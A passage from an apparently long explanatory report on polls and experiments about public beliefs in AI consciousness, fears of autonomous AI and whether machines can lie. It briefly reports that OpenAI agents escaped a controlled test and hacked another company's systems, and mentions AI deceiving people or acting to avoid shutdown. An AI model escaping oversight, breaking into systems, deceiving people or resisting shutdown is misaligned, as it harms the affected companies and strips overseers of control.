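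The researchers also asked about different things. AIMS defines sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences. Colombatto and Fleming asked about subjective experience, as did *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. A machine that saw colours without liking or disliking them would have subjective experience but would not be sentient under the AIMS definition. Few respondents are likely to draw this distinction unprompted, but some may if they are shown a definition.

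### Other effects of wording

How certain people seem about sentient AI also depends on the answer format. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 42% of respondents were not sure whether AI could ever be sentient, 35% thought it could and 24% thought it could not. Yet the same respondents, on average, put the chance of sentient AI within the next 100 years at 60%.

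When asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, most of those who gave a date expected it within 20 years. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) attributes the apparent change in opinion to how the questions were framed. Only the first question let people say they didn't know, and the calculation for the last one left out everyone who thought it would never happen. Someone who has never considered the matter can still enter an arbitrary number.

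A May 2026 question from the polling company Verasight can't measure beliefs about AI because it grouped animals, nature and robots together. Someone thinking of a dog could give the same answer as someone thinking of a chatbot. Although the question is recent, it is no more useful than an older one about AI alone.

The best-known international figure has a milder version of this problem. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has consulted thousands of people in more than 70 countries through its Global Dialogues. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A man who talks to a chatbot about his divorce may feel that it understood him, and answer yes for that reason, while being sure that it is not conscious. The 36.3% is therefore probably higher than the share who thought an AI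 seemed conscious. An AI can also seem conscious to someone who doesn't believe that it is.

### Age, use and country

Anthis and colleagues found that opinions about AI differed significantly by age, and age was one of the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the 2023 supplement. This could be because some age groups talk to AI more, or because the groups grew up with different stories about it. If use explains the difference, the groups' answers should become more alike as chatbots spread.

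Colombatto and Fleming found that heavier users of ChatGPT were more inclined to see it as conscious, which is some evidence that use influences belief. Colombatto took this to demonstrate "the power of language", since a conversation alone can make people think that something very unlike them has a mind. That may be right, but the survey recorded use and belief at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. People who already half-believe that ChatGPT has feelings may use it more because they enjoy talking to it more. Young people may also use it more and find conscious machines more plausible, in which case neither would cause the other.

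The Prolific results are another reason for caution, because the volunteers there had far more experience of AI than the representative sample, yet fewer of them thought it was sentient. Heavier users may see more mind in AI than lighter users in the same group, but this does not necessarily hold when comparing one group with another. If use does encourage the belief, something else about the people on Prolific outweighs that effect. Researchers could settle whether it does by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and comparing them with people who had not.

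The finding fits poorly with the three-factor theory's prediction that people see less mind in a machine as they learn how it works. It doesn't refute the theory, because using a chatbot every day teaches people little about how it works. The 2021 AIMS results are a further hint that ownership and use matter less than one might expect. Owning an AI or robotic device did not predict people's moral concern for AI or their forecasts about it, but how often they read or watched material about AI predicted most of these attitudes.

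Answers also vary widely by region. CIP asked participants whether they agreed with a statement that began "I will always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and ended by denying that AI is conscious. Between 93% and 100% agreed in Arabic-speaking regions, compared with 19% to 22% in southern Europe, and the widest gap was 78 points.

This does not mean that four in five southern Europeans think AI is conscious. The statement covered both the present and the future, so people who doubt that today's AI is conscious could reject it because of the word "always". CIP also spread its thousands of participants over so many countries that some of the groups must have been small, and unanimous agreement is much more likely among 20 people than among 1,000. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size.

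### What people say would persuade them

CIP also looked at which behaviours people find convincing. Adaptive behaviour convinced 58.3%, while statements of empathy, such as a chatbot saying it is sorry to hear about someone's bad day, convinced 36.5%. Participants who believed in AI consciousness described an AI that slowly changed its tone, or one that seemed curious because it asked unprompted questions.

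This makes sense if people discount whatever they think a company has scripted. Customers have heard recorded apologies for long waits for decades, and few think the machine feels sorry. An unprompted question is harder to dismiss as scripted. The finding also fits the idea that surprising behaviour makes people look for a mind behind it.

People may not be swayed by the things they say would convince them. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier study of reactions to chatbot dialogue, in which expressions of emotion and self-reflection were among the main things that made a model seem conscious. CIP found that users' stated preferences did not reliably predict whether they attributed consciousness to an AI.

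The sceptics in CIP's dialogues rarely discussed how AI behaves. They tended to reject in principle the idea that AI could feel or be conscious, and one wrote that AI "is just a bot". More lifelike chatbots may therefore do little to change their minds.

However, many people may not need to decide whether an AI feels or is conscious before they confide in it. In the same dialogues, 27.6% said they would rely on emotional support from an AI if it worked, even knowing it wasn't "genuine".

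## Polls on AI acting on its own and harming people

People can expect AI to do harm even if they are sure it feels nothing. In September 2026, most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger majority worried about what people would do with it.

### People using AI and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

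The pollsters asked which danger concerned people more, so someone worried about both still had to pick one. The share of Americans who fear autonomous AI may therefore be higher than a third.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll in which people could say they worried both about AI models acting on their own to harm people and about people using the models to harm others. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September and weighted the sample to match the population. Most worried about AI acting on its own, and an even larger share worried about people using it to do harm. The order was the same as in Quinnipiac's poll, but here a majority feared autonomous AI. If more than half of Americans worry about AI acting alone and only a third worry about it most, at least one in six worry about it without putting it first.

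The two dangers can also be hard to separate. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to get money out of pensioners, and the agent decides by itself to impersonate their grandchildren. A person is misusing AI, but the AI chose the method. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems". Some may have been thinking of criminals using AI, and others of agents that break in without orders.

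Wanting the government to keep AI under human control is also different from expecting AI to escape that control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

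### From possible to almost certain

Between 17% and 73% of Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity, depending on the question. Three sources besides Quinnipiac and ABC News give recent figures. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a survey by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by Public First, a London research firm, for Politico. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll for the magazine *The Argument*.

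| View | Share | Respondents and date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | US adults, released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September | The Blaze |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | 3,526 registered voters, six days to 5 October | CNA |
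| AI poses at least a significant risk of destroying humanity | 37% | Same as for "moderate" | The Blaze |
| High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | US adults, published 21 October | ABC News |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Same as for "moderate" | The Blaze |

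Far more people agree that AI "could" threaten humanity than think it probably will. The polls differ in their dates and samples, but Politico's three figures come from the same people, so different samples can't explain the drop from 63% to 17%. Headlines tend to use the larger numbers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Politico's respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that option and the rest of the 63% chose something stronger.

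Most of these questions don't specify how AI would destroy humanity. Someone who sees a high risk of extinction may be imagining terrorists who use AI to design a virus, so the 33% in the ABC poll may not all be afraid of autonomous machines. The Reuters/Ipsos question does mention control, but people also say that crime or rents are out of control, so a respondent could agree with it because companies are developing AI faster than the government can regulate it.

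A Russian poll asked more directly about human control. On 3–6 November 2026, the polling company Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI might get out of human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified, and 31% exaggerated. The newspaper puts the total who found them justified at more than 60%, but its figures add up to 59%. Respondents may have thought the fears justified without expecting them to come true, as with a fear of house fires.

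Older Russians were more likely to find the fears justified (68% of those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30). In the United States, younger people tend to be more negative about AI. The ABC poll found that 65% of Americans under 30 think AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The countries may differ, but the contrast could also come from the questions, because a young person may dislike what AI is doing to jobs and still think humans will stay in charge of it.

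Americans' views on extinction divide by party more clearly in some polls than in others. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although people on the left were more likely to call the risk significant.

### Doubting AI's judgement and fearing its independence

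Few Americans think AI makes good decisions unsupervised. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,519 US adults. Only 22% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can make the right decisions without human supervision", while 53% disagreed and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 20% agreed that the systems can tell right from wrong.

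Poor judgement in an AI is a good reason to fear it acting on its own. Carla, from the example of the cancelled train, thought the chatbot was incompetent and also feared its independence. If she had trusted its judgement, she might have been glad that it cancelled the hotel.

People can expect AI to cause accidents without believing that it is clever. In the Wisconsin survey, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. Others may fear an AI that outwits its makers, which would have to be very capable. Pollsters who ask only whether AI will act on its own to harm people can't distinguish between these fears, because both groups will say they are worried.

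Many of the people who distrust AI are also concerned about it. For an earlier release titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026. Of these, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so at least 56% must have been in both groups. The 80% figure covers concern about AI in general, however, and many respondents may have been worried about jobs.

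The surveys also asked about different kinds of AI. In the September poll, Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems", while the Wisconsin researchers asked what generative AI can do now. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed people in October 2025, almost a year before the Quinnipiac poll, but published their report in June 2026. A respondent who pictured an image generator would have had little reason to think it made good decisions, and could still fear future systems.

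Some people think AI doesn't act independently at all. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Anyone who believes this should see human misuse as the main danger, which may help explain why more people chose it in Quinnipiac's poll. Yet 65% of the Wisconsin respondents agreed that a generative AI system should be "held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". They may have meant that somebody, such as the company that sells the system, should answer for the damage.

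A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is further evidence that many people don't think AI is already rebelling. Many respondents said that AI cannot experience genuine emotions. Just under half gave the answer the institute counted as accurate on whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer did so on whether it can act to avoid a shutdown. A wrong or unsure answer about deception doesn't necessarily show complacency, but the results fit poorly with the idea that most people think today's AI can do everything a film robot does.

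In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it (50%) than those who felt they knew hardly anything (31%). Heavy users of AI, however, were less pessimistic than non-users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade, compared with 29% of heavy users. A heavy user may expect the benefits to outweigh the harms and still be very concerned about the harms.

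### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company's systems. In September, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development. If news like this makes people fear autonomous AI, their poll answers should have changed by October.

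The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is the most direct test. In October 2026, 62% of voters agreed, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Opinion could have moved and moved back in the 14 months between the polls, but there is no sign of a lasting change.

Quinnipiac has a longer series on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives:

| Poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
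|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Opinion had therefore worsened before the summer. Much of the increase up to March may have come from people forming an opinion, because the share with no opinion fell by seven points while the share who expected more good fell by four. The two-point drop between March and September 2026 is small enough to be chance. The question is also a poor measure of fears about AI acting on its own, because people may expect AI to harm their daily lives by taking their jobs or filling the internet with rubbish.

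Reuters and Ipsos also ask regularly whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said it was in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about as large, the three-point rise could be chance.

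The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,241 of them again between 16 June and 19 July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that was not statistically significant. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points over the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift.

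Individual answers changed more than the totals suggest. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 means people's answers kept exactly the same pattern. Either some people became more pessimistic while others became less so, or people answered a little carelessly. The second round finished before OpenAI traced the hack to its own agents, so the survey can't show how people reacted to that news.

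More specific opinions did change. In October 2026, 57% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they didn't want the government to let AI choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025. People may be becoming less willing to let AI make dangerous decisions, even though the share who expect a catastrophe hasn't grown. Nobody can tell from two polls whether the summer's news caused the change, which may have come earlier.

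Several other sets of figures can't be read as trends because the questions differed. Quinnipiac found that 80% of respondents were concerned about AI in March and 73% were concerned about human survival in September, but these results don't show that concern fell. Fear of extinction also didn't necessarily rise from 27% in June to 33% in October, since one poll asked voters what was likely and the other asked adults about high risks.

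News about Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is similarly easy to misread. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, published in November, reports that AI entered the top ten fears for the first time. In the survey, 52% of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and 50% that it would harm the economy. But the interviews took place in April, before the summer's incidents, and the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so it could not have made the list in earlier years. Both fears could also be about people misusing AI.

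In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, so most people had heard the news. The questions may be too crude to pick up its effect. A voter who used to think AI could conceivably get out of control, and now thinks it almost certainly will, would have agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement both times. Pollsters could detect that change by repeatedly asking people how likely they think AI is to get out of control. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) identified the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI.

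Worldwide opinion also seems to be changing slowly. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 overview based on the company's annual survey of 32 countries, concludes that opinions about AI are changing more slowly than the technology. The overview predates any reaction to September's warnings.

### Worry, belief and priorities

A question about worry doesn't measure how likely people think a disaster is. Some Quinnipiac respondents who were very concerned about human survival may have expected AI to end it, while others may have put the chance at one in a hundred and thought that risk far too high.

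Pollsters can avoid this problem by asking separate questions. In the survey in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, respondents first rate the chance of a global risk happening within ten years, from less than 5% to more than 95%, and then how bad its impact would be, from minimal to catastrophic. They can therefore call an event both catastrophic and very unlikely. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) likewise asked 2,444 US adults about worry separately from the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

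Believing in a danger doesn't necessarily make it a priority. Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that feelings don't translate directly into actions. In the poll for *The Argument*, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but most of them (25% of all voters) left AI off their list of the two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so make up about 7% of those who expected extinction, so that group was barely more likely to list AI than voters overall, at 6%.

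Some people may feel they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He didn't know where AI would end up and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

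## Experiments on what makes a machine seem to have a mind

Heavier users of ChatGPT are more inclined to see it as conscious, but a survey can't show whether using it changed their minds. Comparing users with non-users can't show this either, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) reports on 82 regular users of a companion chatbot and 135 people who didn't use one. About 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users, and the non-users had to imagine having a companion chatbot. If two groups like these disagree about whether the chatbot is conscious, the cause could be using the chatbot, the kind of person who wants one, or the difference between using something and imagining it.

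Random assignment rules out most of these explanations. Researchers let chance decide who reads which description of a machine, so lonely people, engineers and fans of science fiction are spread roughly evenly across the groups. If one group sees more of a mind in the machine, the description is probably the reason. But people in these experiments often respond to a written description rather than to the machine itself. Most of the researchers below also recruited on Prolific, whose volunteers are unusually sceptical about AI feelings, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the ratings themselves.

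### From acting alone to feeling

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who learn that an AI acts on its own also think it feels. The researchers began with three pilot studies totaling 374 people. Some people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words, others ranked the capacities they associated with each, and the rest tried out draft descriptions of an AI. People associated autonomy with independence, free will and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mainly with pleasure, pain and moods, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, so the everyday idea of sentience includes some autonomy.

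The researchers then invented Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion acts independently and pursues its own goals. In this version, it had recently turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and had stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion could not turn itself on and had stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Both groups then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, before rating its capacities from 0 to 100.

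Readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher, even though that version was about independence rather than feelings. The difference had a Cohen's *d* of 1.30, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary.

In the second experiment, people read either that Corion had felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it had felt nothing. Those who read about the pleasure rated Corion about 37 points more autonomous. In the last two experiments, each person read that Corion was either autonomous or not, and either sentient or not. The effects in the last two rows of the table are Cohen's *d* values calculated from the published test statistics.

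| Experiment | People | What the descriptions varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy only | 1.30 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience only | Not tested | 1.64 |
| 3 | 741 | Both | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Learning that Corion was autonomous had about a fifth as much effect on how sentient people thought it was when they were also told whether it had feelings. Most of the original effect therefore seems to come from people assuming that an autonomous machine has feelings when nobody has told them whether it does. Outside a laboratory, people who hear about something an AI agent did, such as booking the wrong flight, are rarely told whether it has feelings.

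The wording may have inflated the effect in the first experiment. The sentience questions included whether Corion could perceive with its senses, and an assistant that turns itself on when a room cools must somehow detect the change. No participants read a neutral description, so part of the gap may come from how helpless Corion seemed in the other version. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer study, which was very small, did include a neutral description, and describing the computer as able to plan and act independently did not raise ratings of feeling.

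Another weakness of the fourth experiment is that Pauketat and colleagues excluded 114 people for failing an attention check in the group that read about a Corion with neither trait, but at most 22 in any other group. Uneven exclusions can undo random assignment because the groups may no longer be comparable. The third experiment lost no more than seven people from any group and produced nearly the same results, so the exclusions probably had little effect on the fourth experiment's results.

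In all three experiments that varied autonomy, people who read about an autonomous AI were slightly more likely to agree that AI may be harmful. Sentience had this effect only in the second experiment, where people read nothing about autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people fear a sentient machine because they assume it will also be autonomous. If so, they should stop worrying about its sentience once they know that it can't act on its own. The researchers also say the results may differ because they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI.

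### Presenting a chatbot as a companion

Corion is imaginary, and people may be less easily swayed about products they know. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos about real language models, or no video. One video explained how the models produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions. All three videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

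Participants then rated 40 mental capacities on a seven-point scale. Viewers of the companion video rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering at 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. They rated capacities the researchers called "emotional" at 2.15, compared with 1.62, although this set also included having intentions, free will and self-awareness. The video did not affect ratings of physiological capacities.

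The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't simply repeating what they had been told. The researchers found the effect again nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities. But it was modest, and even people who had heard about companions with intentions rated the "emotional" capacities near the bottom of the scale.

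### What a chatbot says about itself

The way a chatbot talks can also affect how conscious it seems. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Three of the researchers scored each passage on eight features, including how much emotion, self-reflection and knowledge the AI showed. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one.

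The researchers analysed each person's ratings separately and found a reliable pattern for 82 people. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 people and expressions of the AI's own emotions for 35, and both were mostly associated with higher ratings. Displays of knowledge were also significant for 39 people, some of whom were in the other groups, and were mostly associated with lower ratings. An AI that explains the causes of the First World War may therefore seem less conscious than one that wonders whether it will miss the conversation.

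Empathy, which the researchers defined as understanding and responding to someone else's feelings, was not among the leading predictors. A chatbot that says it is sorry about a user's bad day may therefore seem less conscious than one that describes a bad day of its own. This fits the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that statements of empathy convinced only about a third of people.

Self-reflection and emotion each had a significant effect on fewer than half of the 82 people, and the numbers were similar. These counts don't measure how much either feature mattered. When the researchers grouped people with similar patterns, they found seven groups, including one that responded mainly to unexpected replies and one that saw less consciousness in fluent writing.

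Because everyone rated the same passages, differences between people can't explain why some passages scored higher. But the passages differed in many ways. A passage in which Claude reflects on its own existence probably also has a philosophical subject, and the subject may be what makes Claude seem conscious. To separate the two, researchers could rewrite a single passage with and without the self-reflection and randomly assign each person to read one version.

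Researchers could also test first-person speech by replacing "I" with "this program". Kang and colleagues did not score first-person speech separately, and the nearest feature on their list was expressing a distinct point of view. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) lists kinds of phrases that can make software seem human, including claims to remember a user and remarks such as "I did not mean to say that". Many of its examples contain "I", but they also imply memory, understanding or intention, so they can't show whether the pronoun matters by itself.

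### Trusting a chatbot's intelligence

People who think a chatbot has a mind don't necessarily believe what it tells them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and about 62% of it was right. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted their first answer.

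The participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. On average, they gave it 12 for experience and 59 for intelligence, which covered capacities like reasoning, planning and memory. People who rated its intelligence higher were much more likely to take its advice, while those who rated its experience higher were slightly less likely to take it.

Ratings of consciousness were more closely related to experience than to intelligence, and barely correlated with whether people took the advice (−0.10). Although 57% of participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the lowest point on the scale, half of all participants gave it 6 or less out of 100.

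Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. They may have had a different kind of trust in mind, since someone can trust a friend with a secret without trusting the friend's knowledge of geography. Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale, which would make their ratings of consciousness and trust correlate without affecting what they did in the quiz.

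Colombatto and colleagues randomised only whether people did the quiz or the ratings first. They call the study an experiment, but they did not manipulate how much mind people saw in ChatGPT. People who think ChatGPT is intelligent may take its advice for that reason, or because they are less sure of their own knowledge of geography and more easily impressed.

The video experiment is better evidence about cause. Viewers of the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than viewers of the tool video did, but trusted the models' output less (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7). Encouraging people to think of a chatbot as a companion therefore doesn't necessarily make them trust the information it gives.

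### After weeks of use

A person who has just watched a video or read about Corion may react differently from someone who talks to a chatbot every evening. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Each week, participants rated how much feeling, agency, consciousness and human likeness Replika, or the games, had. The researchers combined these ratings into one score, so the results can't show whether experience and agency changed separately.

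Before anyone knew which task they would get, the researchers measured how lonely people were and how much they wanted someone to talk to. The more people wanted someone to talk to, the more mind they later saw in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and the relationship was similar after one, two and three weeks. Loneliness did not predict how much mind they saw (0.03). Among people playing word games, wanting someone to talk to was not related to how much mind they saw in their games, though they too attributed some mental qualities to them.

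People can be lonely without wanting company, because those who have been lonely for years may have stopped looking for it. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an older experiment in which people told they would probably end up alone saw more mind in technology. They suggest that such experiments may have made people want company rather than made them lonely. Their own evidence for this is a correlation, because they could randomly assign people to use Replika but not to want company.

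*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) provides some evidence on whether people come to see more or less mind in a chatbot over several weeks, which Guingrich and Graziano did not test with Replika. People who already had an AI companion talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for four weeks. In the first week, they found it about as humanlike as their own companion. In the second week, they rated it 0.67 points lower than their companion. The gap narrowed to 0.35 points in the third week and 0.27 in the fourth, both small enough to be chance.

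These people seem to have brought expectations from their own companion to the new chatbot, then lost some of them and later partly recovered them. Researchers who measured only the first two weeks might have concluded that the impression of a mind fades with use, and researchers who started in the second week might have concluded that it grows. A ten-minute experiment may mostly measure what people expected beforehand. New users' impressions could change differently, because they have no companion to compare the chatbot with.

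### People who no behaviour would convince

Some people would not accept that an AI was conscious no matter how it behaved. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 people imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and acted exactly like humans. On average, participants thought even the most advanced system was about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

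Ratings were higher in scenarios where experts said the system was conscious, the participant formed an emotional bond with it, it had a physical body, or it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came when the AI had started as a human and gradually changed into a machine, keeping the person's memories and other psychological traits.

Two of the changes concern where the AI came from. This makes sense if people treat behaviour as evidence of consciousness only in things they already think could be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a living brain can explain a machine's tears as good engineering. It is harder for them to deny that a machine that used to be a person is conscious, because they would have to claim that the person's experience stopped at some point while they were becoming a machine.

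The comparison with an ant uses average ratings, which describe few participants well. For the more advanced systems, many participants gave very low ratings and others gave very high ones. More humanlike machines might convince only one of these groups. However, the participants were only imagining these machines, and the effect of an emotional bond suggests that some sceptics might change their minds after living with one.

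### Which theories the results favour

A modified version of the three-factor theory explains the most. People whose first guess about a machine comes from what they know about humans would assume that an autonomous Corion has feelings, because humans who choose their own goals also have feelings. The theory also explains why the effect shrank when the description ruled out feelings. Its claim about the need for company holds too, if that need means wanting company rather than being lonely.

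Its prediction about knowledge had less support. People who watched the video about how language models work saw as much mind in them as people who watched nothing. In the South Korean study, people who knew more about language models thought AI consciousness more likely, with a correlation of 0.34. Neither result suggests that a little education makes people see less mind in chatbots. However, a short video may teach too little to change people's views, and people already interested in machine consciousness may read more about language models.

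Dennett's intentional stance fits the quiz results. Someone deciding whether to accept ChatGPT's answer needs to judge what it knows, and gains nothing by supposing that it is happy. The stance is less useful for explaining the assumption that Corion has feelings, because a reader can predict that Corion will turn itself on without supposing that it enjoys the breeze.

Most of these researchers asked people what they believed, so they hardly tested the claim that people treat computers socially out of habit. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites a review that supports this claim. The review found that people regularly attribute beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have neither, especially when the systems use language and respond to what people do.

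None of the experiments varied what people had read or watched about AI over the years. Readers may have assumed that an autonomous Corion had feelings because humans have both traits, or because the robots they remember from films do. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so the Corion experiments can't distinguish between them.

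## Studies of when people say a machine has lied

When Ben called the chatbot's false refund confirmation a lie, he was attributing knowledge and goals to it, not feelings. Most people readily accuse an imaginary robot of lying, but people who have had bad answers from a real chatbot seem much less inclined to think it meant to mislead them.

### What makes a statement a lie

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. In 1981, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested how much each feature matters by giving people eight stories that covered every combination. The speaker's belief mattered most, and whether the statement was false mattered least. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a claim that happened to be true, 70% still said the speaker was lying. By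 this standard, Ben's chatbot would have been lying even if the rail company had approved the refund a minute earlier without the chatbot knowing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie needs an intention to deceive. Kneer gives the example of a married woman who leaves an office party with her lover and says she is only dropping the other woman off on the way home. Everyone at the office knows about the affair, so she can hardly hope to fool them. Most people call statements like this lies, but they also tend to say that the speaker intends to deceive.

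*Can a Question Be a Lie?* (2021) reports experiments in which people accepted that a question can be a lie if it takes for granted something the speaker believes to be false. A chatbot could therefore lie by asking "Would you like a receipt for your refund?" when there was no refund.

A machine can produce a false sentence. Kneer argues that the other two features don't require a humanlike mind, only internal states that work like beliefs and goals. It is hard to establish whether a real language model has even these states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. Suppose a researcher tells a model that France has moved its capital to Lyon, and the model then says that the capital is Lyon. The model may have changed its belief, be playing along with what it takes to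 be a fiction, or be saying what it expects to be rewarded for.

### The receptionist who said the manager was out

Kneer avoided this problem by telling people what the machine thought. He recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 333 who passed his checks. Each read one version of a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced AI-run robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that the manager is not in the hotel.

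In half the versions, the manager is in her office. In the others, she has gone out without Ken knowing, so what he says is true by accident. Participants answered yes or no to whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he actually did. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the rest of the table follows from his regression results.

| Percentage who said that Ken... | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
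|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
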